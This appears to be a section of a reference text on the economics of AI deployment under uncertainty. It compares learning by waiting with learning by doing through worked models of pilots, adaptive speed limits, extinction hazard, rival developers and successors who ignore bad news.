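The permanent release from the first section, with its payoffs of 2, 10 and −20 and a 0.3 prior probability of harm, shows both effects if the developer can release early to any share x of customers. Suppose evidence of harm appears before the second choice with probability i if the system is harmful, and never if it is safe. A developer who sees no such evidence deploys to everyone else. The plan is worth

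2x + 7 − 6(1 − i + ix)

because a harmful system reaches everyone if it goes undetected, but only the share x if the developer detects it.

With no information, this is 2x + 1, so the developer should release to everyone. If i is two thirds whatever the developer does, it is 5 − 2x, so they should release to no one. But if the chance of detection equals the share of customers exposed, so that i = x, the best exposure is two thirds. At that point, extra early exposure loses 2 per unit with i held fixed, and the information it produces adds 2 per unit. The information is as good as in the waiting case, but the best exposure is two thirds instead of zero.

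### Acemoglu and Lensman: learning by waiting

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy with many sectors, each of which can use an old technology or a new one whose quality grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, an outcome the paper calls a disaster. If a disaster happens, each sector already using the new technology has some probability of being unable to switch back. The planner is risk-neutral, so the previous section's check on attitudes to risk does not apply.

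If a disaster is coming, it arrives at a constant rate λ, however many sectors have adopted. Time without a disaster is therefore good news. If μ is the current probability that a disaster will ever happen, it falls at the rate

λμ(1 − μ)

A sector should use the new technology once the extra output exceeds the expected loss from a disaster. That loss is the product of μλ (the chance per year that the disaster strikes), the probability that the sector cannot switch back, and the lasting loss if it cannot. As μ falls and the new technology improves, more sectors meet this condition, so gradual adoption is best.

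In the paper's numerical example, the initial probability that a disaster is coming is 20%. If one is coming, it is expected to take 20 years to arrive, and half of all adopting sectors would be unable to switch back. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability has fallen to about 8%. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. With output from the old technology growing at 2% a year, full adoption of the new one takes about 40 years if its output grows at 2.6% a year and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8%.

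A better technology should therefore spread more slowly, which Acemoglu and Lensman call surprising. They explain that damage grows with the technology's capabilities, and that when future output grows quickly, a short delay sacrifices little of the total. In their equations, the first sectors adopt after about 18 years in the slow-growth case and about 9 in the fast one, so adoption of the faster-growing technology starts sooner but takes much longer to reach the most dangerous sectors.

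The result depends on damage growing in proportion to quality. The *Online Appendix* (2024) holds damage constant instead, and faster growth then speeds up adoption. It describes proportional damage as more natural for AI, since a model that writes better can also produce better disinformation.

These results do not isolate the effect of expecting to learn. λ is both the speed of learning and the rate at which a disaster arrives, so raising it also changes the danger. Adoption would be gradual even without learning if the new technology's advantage grew slowly enough. The 40- and 60-year figures are estimates of how cautious society should be overall, not of how much caution anticipated learning adds.

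### Gans: learning by doing

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, makes the comparison directly. A planner chooses what share of the economy adopts AI in each of two periods. Each unit of adoption brings a benefit b per period and, if AI is harmful, damage d, which is larger than b. If AI is harmful, the probability that the planner finds out before the second period equals the share of the economy that adopted AI in the first.

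Suppose b is 1, d is 4, adoption is reversible and both periods count equally. A planner who will learn nothing adopts if the probability of harm is below 25%. A planner who can learn by doing should adopt fully up to a probability of 40%. At 35%, for example, full adoption loses 0.4 on average in the first period. But it reveals the truth, and continuing only if AI is safe gains 0.65 in the second. (The formula for this threshold in Gans's draft has a minus sign where the draft's own payoffs imply a plus, and would give 67%.)

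In this example, a small trial is worse than either no adoption or full adoption. If the probability of harm is 35% and less than 38% of the economy adopts, the absence of bad news is such weak evidence that the planner would still stop in the second period, so the information from the trial has no value. A modeller who checks only whether the first unit of adoption has a net benefit would conclude that adoption should be zero, when full adoption is best. With learning by doing, comparing the total value of several levels of exposure is therefore safer than relying on the first-order condition.

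Gans also adapts Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption to the same two periods and calls it "lab learning". The table shows how each kind of learning affects first-period adoption, compared with no learning. A planner is optimistic if they would adopt without learning, and pessimistic if they would not.

| | Adoption reversible | Adoption irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Learning by doing | Faster | Slower if optimistic, faster if pessimistic |
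| Learning by waiting | No effect | Slower if optimistic, no effect if pessimistic |

"Faster" here means that learning raises the marginal return to adoption. An optimistic planner who can reverse adoption already adopts fully, so learning cannot increase the amount adopted.

Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's work, describes the precautionary argument as "turned on its head" when only real use reveals harm. That claim is too strong when adoption is irreversible, because an optimistic planner should still slow down. In the permanent release above, for example, learning by doing lowered exposure from 100% to 67%.

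Expecting to learn from deployment can speed up a pessimistic planner, but this effect also has limits. With the payoffs of the permanent release, a developer who will learn nothing should not release if the probability of harm is above 0.4. If the chance of detecting harm equals the share of customers exposed, the developer should instead release to about 62% of customers when the probability is between 0.4 and 0.44. Above 0.44, they should release to no one, because the expected loss from the test would exceed the value of what they would learn.

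Gans finds that reducing the harm from a system can also weaken the case for adopting it quickly. If adoption is reversible and people can learn whether a system is harmful only by using it, the value of discovering that it is harmful is the damage avoided by stopping it. A planner who has already invested in limiting that damage gains less from finding out early.

### Which dangers appear only in use

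Gans agrees with Acemoglu and Lensman that irreversible damage is a reason for caution, but disagrees with them about whether society can learn about AI's dangers without widespread adoption.

Acemoglu and Lensman say they assumed learning by waiting to keep their model simple, but they defend it as reasonable because people can gradually recognise many misuses of a technology before it is in wide use. Gans accepts this for some products. Regulators test drugs and building materials before sale, and such tests work when the product behaves the same way outside the laboratory. They work less well when the harm depends on how people respond. For example, laboratory tests can measure the direct effects of a new social media algorithm, but not how behaviour changes once a whole society uses it. In schools, AI may demotivate students by making assessment harder, but it may also give them new ways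 to learn, which a short trial could miss even while it showed the harm.

Acemoglu and Lensman partly concede the point in their conclusion, where they say that early adoption may teach society about misuse or about how to use the technology safely, which may justify experiments in a few sectors. But they add that early adoption may also increase the risks. *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans 2024) recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause, so that people can find the harms while they can still limit the damage. Both positions allow limited use, so the practical disagreement is about how much use it takes to learn something.

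Developers learn a good deal about AI's risks before release, although Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has said that the only appropriate way to address those risks is to release products and learn (quoted in Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*). In red-teaming, for instance, developers hire experts to look for a system's vulnerabilities. This suits dangers that depend mainly on what a model can do, such as helping with a cyberattack, because a few skilled people can try to get the model to do it. But political polarisation or a gradual loss of skills depends on what millions of users do, so a small group of testers may never see it.

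Developers can also choose an option between laboratory testing and full release. In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a restricted release of its Claude Mythos model. Guerreiro and colleagues describe it as a way to learn about possible risks before wider deployment. They recall that when they first presented their paper, people often found it implausible that a company would limit deployment for this reason. The release is evidence that developers can restrict deployment in practice, and that at least one expected to learn from doing so. Other evidence is needed to show that restricted use reveals dangers that internal testing misses.

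The record since 2023 is also hard to interpret, because developers tested their systems, released them and watched people use them over the same years. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, argue that continued scaling has taught people a great deal about the benefits and dangers of AI. But the record does not show how much developers would have learned from testing alone, which is the figure a model of learning by doing needs.

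Learning may also require time and use together, as in Koh and Sanguanmoo's example of a side effect that becomes visible only after enough time has passed. A brief wide release and a long period of laboratory work might then both fail to reveal a danger that a long period of moderate use would reveal. A modeller who adds up separate amounts of learning from time and from use would miss it too.

### A small pilot can be enough

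Suppose a pilot with 5% of customers reveals whether the system is safe, and any smaller pilot reveals nothing. The payoffs are the same as for the permanent release, so customers in the pilot keep the system even if it proves harmful.

Suppose the probability of harm is 0.3. The pilot gains 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 immediately. If the system is safe, the developer then deploys it to everyone and gains 10. If it is harmful, the pilot causes a loss of 0.05 × 20 = 1. The expected value of the pilot is therefore 0.1 + 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 1 = 6.8, compared with only 3 for an immediate full release.

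If the probability of harm is 0.5, a developer who will learn nothing should never release the system, because even an immediate release is worth 2 + 5 − 10 = −3. The pilot is worth 0.1 + 5 − 0.5 = 4.6, so learning by doing raises the best exposure from zero to 5%.

| How the developer learns | Best exposure if the probability of harm is 0.3 | Value | Best exposure if it is 0.5 | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
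| Not at all | 100% | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| By waiting | 0 | 7 | 0 | 5 |
| From use, and 5% reveals the truth | 5% | 6.8 | 5% | 4.6 |
| From use, and the chance of detection equals the share exposed | 67% | 3.7 | 0 | 0 |

Learning by doing therefore supports enough exposure to be informative, which may not be much. Once we have learned the truth from exposing 5% of customers, we learn nothing by exposing more, and at these probabilities of harm doing so adds an expected loss. The claim that we can learn only by deploying supports a wide release only if we would learn much less from a narrow one.

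The pilot can be better than full release even if its verdict is sometimes wrong. When the probability of harm is 0.3, the verdict has to be right more than 69% of the time. The threshold is the same for a test that comes with waiting, because the 95% of customers held back are in the same position in both cases.

A laboratory test may still be better than a pilot if the pilot's damage is out of proportion to its size. Suppose a harmful system can spread beyond the customers in the pilot, so that the pilot causes a fraction f of the damage of a full release. At a probability of harm of 0.3, the pilot is worth 7.1 − 6f. A laboratory test with 80% accuracy was worth 4.4 in the first section, so it is better than the pilot if f is above 0.45. If the damage is proportional to the pilot's size, however, the laboratory test would need to be more than 98% accurate to be better. A modeller should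 therefore check whether a smaller release would do proportionally less harm before recommending a pilot.

Lessons from the pilot must also apply to the full release. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models companies that adopt AI for commercial reasons, with no danger to society. In this model, a pilot is better than waiting exactly when the capability it builds is worth more than the pilot costs. Tewari adds that advice to "start small" is incomplete unless it specifies whether doing so builds capability that transfers to a larger system. For a dangerous system, a pilot with careful volunteers may reveal little about how criminals would use the system.

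### How many people to test on, and who decides

Guerreiro and colleagues treat the size of the test as a choice. In their model, a developer can release a system to some number of users in the first period, then release it to everyone or withdraw it in the second. If m is the number of test users and K is the number needed to be sure of getting information, the probability of getting it from a smaller test is

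(m/K)^a

where a is below 1. The first few users are then the most informative, and each further user adds less. If a full release looks too risky, the best test is therefore small enough to limit the damage but never zero. Gans assumed instead that detection rises in proportion to use, which made small trials worthless to a pessimistic planner.

The best size also depends on a benefit-cost ratio R, which compares the expected later gain from having the information with the expected loss per user in the first period. If a is ½ and only testing the whole population guarantees the information, the best share to test is (R/2)². When R is ½, this means testing about 6% of the population for a 25% chance of getting the information. When R is 1, it means testing 25% for a 50% chance.

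The developer's ratio is higher than society's because the developer ignores most of the harm to other people and underestimates its size. The developer therefore tests on too many people, and may later release a system that a planner would withdraw.

This model has two limits that matter for AI. Guerreiro and colleagues ignore the fixed costs of testing, and they note that with such costs, some systems would be neither tested nor released. They also assume that the developer can reverse the first release. They represent irreversible release by giving the second period no weight, so information has no value and there is no reason to test. This is too extreme for the 5% pilot if releasing a system permanently to a few people still leaves the developer to decide about everyone else.

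Taxes on harm would correct the developer's incentives if everyone agreed about the risks. But an optimistic developer expects to pay little and still releases too much. A regulator could in principle set a tax that corrects for this optimism, but it would have to know what the developer really believes. Developers could pay less by saying they were pessimistic.

Guerreiro and colleagues therefore propose regulation in two stages. The regulator first permits a full release or requires a test on a limited number of users, then uses the results to approve or withdraw the system. In their model, this gives the best outcome even if the regulator doesn't know the developer's beliefs. They compare it with the "regulatory sandboxes" in which more than 50 financial regulators let companies try new products on a limited number of customers.

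### Speed limits when both kinds of learning matter

In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, information can come both from the passage of time and from use of the technology. A company raises the technology's level over several periods and cannot lower it again. The company may know more than the regulator, and it is less affected by harm, relative to its gains, than society is. The regulator does not know what else the company might learn or exactly what the company wants.

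They study an "adaptive speed limit", which caps the level of the technology in each period and changes as evidence arrives. The regulator sets the cap by working out how far they would go themselves, given what they know. The company may go as far as the cap without penalty, or stop earlier.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule gives a better worst-case guarantee, whatever the company might learn or want. If the company knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, no rule can do better than direct control by the regulator. The speed limit does at least as well as direct control in every other case. If the company goes more slowly than the speed limit, it has a reason to hold back even though it feels the harm less than society does, so society benefits from the delay too.

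In the pilot example, such a rule would cap exposure at 5% in the first period, then raise the cap to 100% if the system proved safe and leave it at 5% if not. Suppose the company already knows privately that the system is harmful. If it bears more than a tenth of the later damage, it will release to no one, because it would gain 2 per unit now and lose more than 2 per unit later. The cap allows this, whereas a rule requiring a 5% pilot would not.

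The speed limit is also time-consistent, which means the regulator never has a reason to replace it partway through. A different rule might reward the company for advancing up to the same cap and still give the same worst-case guarantee, but the regulator would later prefer to cancel the reward, because without it the company is more likely to stop when it receives bad news. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that if the technology has a finite number of levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only rule that is time-consistent and gives the best guarantee against both kinds of uncertainty about the company.

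These results concern the form of regulation, so they do not determine whether anticipated learning raises or lowers exposure. With the 5% pilot, the first-period cap is the same whether the probability of harm is 0.3 or 0.5. Without learning, the best exposure would be full release at 0.3, which is far above the cap, and zero at 0.5, where the cap permits a pilot. The regulator has to work out the cap from the payoffs, the prior and what limited use can reveal. The proof assumes that the regulator can enforce the cap, and Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set it and how to monitor it.

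## Check whether the harm ends the decision problem

In the examples so far, someone can still use the information. A developer whose 5% pilot goes badly takes the loss and doesn't release the system to everyone else, and a planner who learns that emissions do severe harm cuts them. After extinction, nobody is left to change course, so learning can help only if a warning comes before the harm.

A permanent loss of control over AI would also end the decision problem, even if people survived it. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use a common definition of existential risk that includes outcomes in which people live on but can never escape a much worse situation. They expect an AI takeover to be irreversible, which would leave no room for trial and error. Survivors might know exactly what went wrong but be unable to correct it.

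### The price of survival

Suppose first-period exposure can affect the second period only by preventing anyone from reaching it, not by limiting later choices or adding to later damage. The expected loss from an extra unit of exposure is then the chance that it kills everyone, multiplied by the value of the future they would lose.

The derivation that follows is this reference's own and does not come from the literature. Write p(z) for the chance of death per unit of exposure in state z, and w(x₂, z) for the value of reaching the second period and choosing x₂. The whole plan is worth

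B(x) + E[(1 − p(z)·x) · w(x₂, z)]

so the price of one more unit of exposure is

E[p(z) · w(x₂, z)]

A planner who will know z can choose the best x₂ for each state, so w is at least as high in every state as it is for a planner who must choose without knowing z. Since p(z) is never negative, perfect information never lowers the price and never raises the best first-period exposure. Unlike Epstein's proof, this argument does not require each extra unit of exposure to be less valuable than the last.

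Suppose an AI system has a 0.2 probability of being dangerous. If it is, full exposure in either period kills everyone with probability 0.3. Operating the system in the second period is worth 1, and the future after that is worth 10 if people survive.

A planner who will learn nothing operates the system in the second period, because the gain of 1 exceeds the expected loss of 0.2 × 0.3 × 10 = 0.6. If the system is dangerous, reaching the second period is therefore worth 1 + 0.7 × 10 = 8 to this planner, and the expected loss per unit of first-period exposure is 0.2 × 0.3 × 8 = 0.48. A planner who will learn the truth shuts a dangerous system down, so reaching the second period is worth 10 and the expected loss per unit rises to 0.2 × 0.3 × 10 = 0.60. If the first-period gain from exposure x is x − x²/2, expecting to learn lowers the best first-period exposure from 0.52 to 0.40.

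The informed planner has more to lose by gambling with the future in the first period, because they will take better care of it in the second. The uninformed planner will gamble with it again, so they have less to lose.

A more valuable future does not always make this effect stronger. If the later future is worth 15, learning raises the price from 0.69 to 0.90. But if it is worth 100, the uninformed planner would also shut the system down in the second period, and the price is 6 with or without learning. Someone who thinks the future is extremely valuable has a strong reason for caution now, but expecting to learn more may not strengthen that reason.

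The argument also covers a permanent loss of control that people survive. The harm is then the difference between the future they could have had and the one they are left with. Information cannot improve the future they are left with, because they can no longer act on what they learn.

### Warnings and false reassurance

This rule need not hold when the signal is imperfect. Suppose the probability that the system is dangerous is 0.5. A planner who will learn nothing would shut it down in the second period, so the expected loss from first-period exposure is 0.5 × 0.3 × 10 = 1.5. If an 80% accurate test is coming, the planner will operate the system after a pass. One in five dangerous systems passes by mistake, so reaching the second period with a dangerous system is now worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 8 = 9.6, and the expected loss falls to 1.44. The planner is still better off with the test, because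 they can operate a system that is probably safe. But they also take a risk they would otherwise have avoided, so they have slightly less to lose in the first period.

Some signals can only warn of danger. Suppose the probability of danger is again 0.2, and a dangerous system gives a clear warning before the second choice with probability q, while a safe one never does. The price is then 0.48 + 0.12q. If a dangerous system never gives a warning, q is 0 and learning has no effect, however much researchers might have understood later. A modeller therefore needs to estimate q specifically, because a general forecast of scientific progress doesn't provide it.

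If warnings come only from use, the prospect of learning can be a reason for more exposure, as in the earlier models of learning by doing. Suppose q equals the share of full exposure chosen in the first period. Full exposure then lowers the expected value of the future by 0.20, compared with 0.48 if the planner learns nothing, because a planner who survives will know whether to stop.

This requires warnings that people can survive. If the only possible sign of danger is the catastrophe itself, survivors have seen nothing go wrong, which is weak evidence of safety. Suppose the probability of danger is 0.4, so that an uninformed planner would shut the system down in the second period. If people survive full exposure, the probability falls to about 32%, just low enough to make operating the system worthwhile. The chance of learning this is worth 0.04, but the expected loss from the exposure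 is 0.4 × 0.3 × 10 = 1.2.

### Step hazard and state hazard

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state risks, which accumulate for as long as humanity is vulnerable, from step risks, which spike during a single event. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) gives asteroid strikes as an example of a state risk and the creation of the first superintelligence as an example of a step risk. For AI systems, state risk accumulates with each month a system operates, and step risk accumulates with each unit of capability gained.

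The example above has state hazard, which ends when the developer shuts the system down. Step hazard comes from the advance itself, such as training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. A developer who later regrets the step cannot undo that risk by shutting the model down.

To compare the two, suppose that under step hazard a dangerous system kills everyone with probability 0.3 when the developer first takes the step, and is harmless after that. The table gives the smallest first-period gain that justifies full exposure now. A negative figure means that going ahead is right even at a small immediate loss.

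| | No learning | Perfect learning | Effect of learning on exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| State hazard, can start later | 0.48 | 0.60 | Lowers it |
| Step hazard, can start later | 0.06 | 0.46 | Lowers it |
| State hazard, now or never | 0.08 | −0.20 | Raises it |
| Step hazard, now or never | −0.34 | −0.34 | None |

When the developer can start later, learning favours caution with either kind of hazard. The effect is larger for step hazard, because a developer who has already taken the step can't act on what they learn, while one who is running a system can still shut it down.

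The last two rows cover a developer who must start now or lose the chance, for example because rivals would take the market. Holding back is then worth 10. With state hazard, going ahead is worth 0.8 × 11 + 0.2 × 0.7 × 8 = 9.92 if the developer will learn nothing. If they will learn the truth, they can stop a dangerous system before it runs for a second period, so the 8 becomes 10 and the total rises to 10.2. The prospect of learning therefore makes going ahead the better choice, even though the harm is extinction. With step hazard, going ahead is worth 10.34 either way, because all the danger comes before the developer could learn the truth.

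The effect of a slower pace also depends on the kind of hazard. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, study known risks, so their models involve no learning about the danger. State hazard depends only on the level of technology, so faster progress means less time at each dangerous level. This lowers the total risk if the hazard eventually falls towards zero quickly enough. If it falls too slowly, catastrophe is certain at the original pace, but permanently faster progress can make survival possible. If it never falls towards zero, catastrophe is certain at any speed. In their simplest case of step hazard, each advance carries a fixed risk, and changing its date leaves the total unchanged. Stopping for good avoids the risk of later steps, but any existing state hazard continues.

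They also give a case in which faster progress is more dangerous. If safety improves with time and not with technology, a society that advances quickly reaches dangerous levels of technology before it can handle them. In their example, the hazard is the level of technology divided by the square of the time elapsed, and faster growth can reduce a positive chance of long-term survival to zero.

Waiting for information can therefore be dangerous in itself. In a later version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) point out that much of the literature assumes stagnation is perfectly safe. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

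Suppose some other danger will kill everyone with probability 0.05 during the first period unless the developer takes the step now. In the step-hazard example with a later start, waiting to learn the truth is then worth 0.95 × 10.8 = 10.26, which is less than the 10.34 from taking the step. Learning still favours caution, since it raises the smallest gain needed to justify the step, from −0.46 to −0.08. But the developer should go ahead, because this effect is too small to outweigh the danger of waiting.

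### Why high risk aversion favours caution here

*The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024) asks how much existential risk a society should accept in return for the benefits of AI. The figures below come from the working-paper version, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023). In its simpler model, society decides how many years to use an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% chance of extinction a year. After that choice, all the growth and risk arrive at once, so society never learns anything that could change the decision.

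The best choice depends on the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts this value at 6 in the United States today. The value rises as people grow richer, because they have more to lose and get less from extra consumption. Society should stop when the value reaches 10, the ratio of the growth rate to the extinction rate.

If c is consumption relative to today's level, the value of a year of life is 6 + log c when γ is 1, and 7c − 1 when γ is 2. With γ at 1, the value reaches 10 only when people are 55 times as rich as today. With γ at 2, it reaches 10 when they are 57% richer.

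| γ | Years of AI use | Consumption relative to today | Extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

When γ is above 1, utility has an upper limit, so even enormous wealth can add only a limited amount to a life that is already good, while extinction takes away all of that life's value. The answer also depends heavily on the hazard, which Jones says is made up for illustration. If the hazard is 2% a year, society should not use the AI at all, even if γ is 1.

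This is compatible with the earlier finding that a γ above 1 makes anticipated learning a reason for more exposure. Jones compares societies with different values of γ, none of which expects to learn, while the earlier result compares the same society with and without anticipated learning. In the earlier example of a toxic good, a higher γ also lowered exposure when the planner expected to learn nothing, as Jones finds.

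Extinction also differs from repairable damage in the kind of harm it does. Repairable damage leaves people poorer, which is why γ could decide the sign in the earlier models. Extinction leaves no one alive to be poorer, so the total value of the future matters instead, and perfect information does not lower the value of survival at any γ.

A high γ can, however, remove the effect of learning by making the extra consumption from AI less valuable relative to staying alive. In the survival example, if operating the system in the second period is worth 0.4 instead of 1, an uninformed planner would shut it down, as an informed planner would if it were dangerous, so the price is 0.60 with or without learning. In a model with both repairable damage and extinction, a γ above 1 can make learning favour exposure through the repairable damage and caution through the extinction risk, and the modeller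 has to calculate which effect is larger.

A high γ implies caution, but Jones finds one important exception, when AI also lengthens lives. In a second model, AI brings permanent growth of 10% a year but carries a single, immediate risk of extinction. If γ is 2, society should accept a risk of up to 4.9%. If the AI also halves the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, the limit rises to 29%. Longer lives do not lose value the way extra consumption does, so they can compensate for a much larger risk.

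Growiec and Prettner also find that a planner with a realistic level of risk aversion would pay a great deal to reduce extinction risk, and might give up transformative AI if the risk could not be reduced to zero. Jones does not model such a reduction, but notes that it may be best to delay using AI until the risk can be lowered. This is a different reason for delay than expecting to learn how large the risk is.

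### Information and protection

Delay can bring both information about how dangerous a system is and protection that makes it less dangerous. Koh and Sanguanmoo separate the two by starting with a model in which time brings only information. They then add a chance that a harmful technology becomes safe over time, which is smaller the further the company has scaled the technology up. Their adaptive speed limit is still the best rule, but the regulator has to recalculate the cap.

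The developer benefits from information only if it changes what they do, and from protection only if they do something dangerous. In the survival example, holding back in the first period is worth 10.4 if the developer will learn nothing and 10.8 if they will learn the truth. Suppose safety research instead halves the chance that a dangerous system kills everyone, from 0.3 to 0.15, without revealing whether the system is dangerous. Holding back is then worth 0.8 × 11 + 0.2 × 9.5 = 10.7.

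With both information and protection, it is worth 10.8, the same as with information alone, because an informed developer would shut a dangerous system down and not need the protection. A modeller who added the separate gains of 0.4 and 0.3 would count part of the benefit twice. If the research lowered the chance of death to 0.05, information would add nothing, because the developer would operate the system whatever they learned.

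The effect of protection can also be mistaken for an effect of learning. Halving the chance of death raises the penalty on first-period exposure from 0.48 to 0.57, although nobody has learned anything about the system. A modeller who describes safety research as "learning" and finds that it favours caution should check whether the hazard itself has fallen.

### Safety research of unknown productivity

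The economist Li Gan, a different author from the Gans of the previous section, studies protection in detail. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a company that divides its computing power among customers, research to make its AI more capable, and safety research. Before any catastrophe, the hazard per month is

(h + k · speed) · e^(−S)

where h is the state hazard of the current model, k is the step hazard per unit of capability, speed is the capability gained per month, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Nobody knows how much a month of research adds to S. A regulator has to choose a rule before finding out, and wants to keep the hazard below about 4.9% a month without letting any stage of development arrive more than a year late.

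Under Gan's "learn-then-replay" policy, the company uses all its computing power for safety research for the first 12 months and does not advance its AI. It then follows the original development path a year late. Its computing power quadruples during the wait, so development takes one eighth of the total instead of one half, and the rest goes to safety research. Customers get nothing until development finishes after 30 months, so they lose 13% of the value of five years of service.

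The policy leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed. The 8% assumes that safety research is only 0.69 times as productive under the policy as at full speed. With equal productivity, the risk would be 2%.

These percentages rest on judgments by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. It judges that, at full speed, progress from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that surpasses top experts at almost everything would take 18 months and carry a 75% risk of catastrophe. Government limits on risk, enforced by outside assessors, would in its judgment cut this to about 40%. Gan treats those limits as a 12-month pause with ordinary safety research, and calculates that each month of research would have to remove 8.3% of all later hazard to lower the risk that much.

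The 8% therefore follows from those judgments and Gan's interpretation of them, and Gan says the magnitudes are not estimates. Others put the danger much lower. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers in which the median risk was 5 to 10%. The policy also depends on research with today's models helping to make much stronger ones safe. If half of that knowledge became useless as capability rose, the policy would keep the hazard below the limit only if safety research were more productive than in the original scenario.

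Gan gives a simple condition for when a pause lowers the risk, assuming that the company afterwards resumes the path it would have followed. The net saving per month is

mA − w

where m is the safety knowledge gained in a month, A is the hazard still ahead, and w is the state hazard of running the current model during the pause. At the start of the scenario this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002 = 0.117. It turns negative just before month 16 of the 18, when the current model is already dangerous and little hazard lies ahead.

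If safety research achieves nothing, m is zero and such a pause only adds to the danger. Slower development can also add to it. In the scenario, if safety research is useless, limiting capability research to 7.7% of computing power raises the risk of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points because the company spends longer running each dangerous model.

Waiting for stronger models before pausing could make the research more productive, but this has little effect in most versions of the scenario. An immediate 12-month pause is best even if productivity triples during development. If half of the early knowledge also becomes useless, the best start moves to about month 9, and the remaining risk is 27% instead of 30%.

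Gan's regulator commits to a rule without expecting to learn how productive safety research is, so the 12-month delay is not an effect of anticipated learning. But a regulator who learned enough to rule out any productivity below that of the original scenario could choose a version of the policy under which customers lose 4.1% of five-year service instead of 13%. That version begins with 7.5 months of pure safety research instead of 12. Since both versions begin with this research, a regulator could start it and set its length after seeing the evidence. Expecting that evidence would reduce customers' expected loss of service without changing the first step.

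## Check who will act on the information

Gan's regulator can hold a company to a rule throughout its development, and the model includes no rival who might respond. Most of the results so far rest on a similar assumption, that whoever holds back today also makes the later choice and responds sensibly to what they learn. When someone else may make that choice, or it may be made badly, waiting is worth less, and sometimes nothing.

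### A rival who may deploy anyway

In the original permanent release, waiting for the truth was worth 7, but less if the developer might release a harmful system anyway. A rival can have the same effect. Suppose that a rival will release a similar system with probability r even if it is harmful, and that this brings the developer the same second-period payoffs as the developer's own release. With payoffs of 2, 10 and −20 and a 0.3 prior probability of harm, waiting is then worth

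0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 × r = 7 − 6r

Deploying now is still worth 3, so the case for waiting ends when r reaches two thirds.

The assumption about payoffs fits harm that falls on everyone. If a harmful system hurts only the company that releases it, for example through lawsuits, the developer loses nothing from the rival's recklessness except perhaps some sales. The formula is the same whether the rival acts before the evidence arrives or sees it and ignores it. But a rival who would stop on seeing the evidence adds nothing to r if the developer shares it in time, so a developer who plans to wait should also plan to publish the evidence.

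Learning still favours caution here. A developer who will learn nothing gets 1 by waiting, whatever r is, so perfect information adds 6(1 − r) to the value of waiting. As r rises, this addition becomes too small to outweigh the immediate gain of 2, and at r = 1 it is zero.

With less convenient assumptions, the case for waiting ends sooner:

| Value of waiting (deploying now is worth 3) | r = 0 | r = 1/3 | r = 2/3 | r = 1 | Waiting is better if r is below |
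|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect information | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 67% |
| Test 80% accurate | 4.4 | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1 | 41% |
| Perfect information, and a rival who releases takes the whole benefit | 7 | 2.7 | −1.7 | −6 | 31% |

In the last row, a developer who waits while the rival releases gets nothing from a safe system and still suffers from a harmful one. If r is between 31% and 67%, the developer should deploy now, although society would do better if they waited. Competition tends to discourage precaution because the developer who waits bears the whole loss of the market but shares the benefit of avoiding the harm with everyone else.

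The number of rivals matters too. Suppose each would release a harmful system with probability 20%, independently of the others. With four rivals, the chance that none does so is 41%, and waiting is worth about 3.5 under the original payoffs. With five, the chance falls to 33% and the value of waiting to just under 3. So even when every company is fairly careful, there can be so many that none has a good reason to wait.

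### A successor who may ignore bad news

Even without a rival, new managers or a new government may make the second choice and ignore bad news. If they ignore it with probability q, waiting is worth 7 − 6q, by the same arithmetic. If a rival may also release the system, with probability r, it stays shelved after bad news with probability (1 − r)(1 − q), and waiting is better only if this probability is above one third. It is 0.36 when r and q are both 40%, which is just enough, but 0.30 when both are 45%.

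*Optimists, Pessimists, and the Precautionary Principle* reaches a compatible result in a two-period model with irreversibility, where decision-makers differ in how optimistic they are. The precautionary principle applies more often if the same decision-maker chooses in both periods, or if research is better at reducing uncertainty.

Someone who distrusts their successor may prefer to leave them no choice. If the probability of harm is 0.5, leaving the decision open is worth 5 − 10q. A permanent ban is worth 0, so it is better when q exceeds one half, even though it gives up the chance to release a safe system. The difficulty of repealing a law was earlier a reason to hesitate, because reassuring evidence might arrive, but here it makes the law useful. The time-consistency of an adaptive speed limit does not solve this problem, since it means only that a regulator with unchanged aims would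 keep to the rule.

### A system that nobody will withdraw

Distrust of later decision-makers can also be a reason for restraint. With free withdrawal, deploying now was worth 9, compared with 7 for waiting. But if there is a probability w that whoever is in charge later will leave a harmful system running, deploying now is worth 9 − 6w. Waiting is still worth 7 if the developer can trust the same people not to launch a harmful system, so waiting is better once w exceeds one third. At w = 1, deploying now is worth 3, the same as if the release were permanent, because nobody will withdraw a harmful system.

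This argument needs more than general pessimism about later decisions. A successor who ignores bad news may also launch a harmful system that the developer had held back, so deploying now is worth 9 − 6w and waiting is worth 7 − 6q. Waiting is better only if w − q is greater than 1/3. If w and q are equal, deploying now is better by 2, however bad the successor is.

There are plausible reasons for w to be higher. Once customers depend on a system and it brings in revenue, many people will resist withdrawing it, whereas a system that has never been released has fewer defenders. However, q could be higher where a regulator can order a recall but cannot block a launch.

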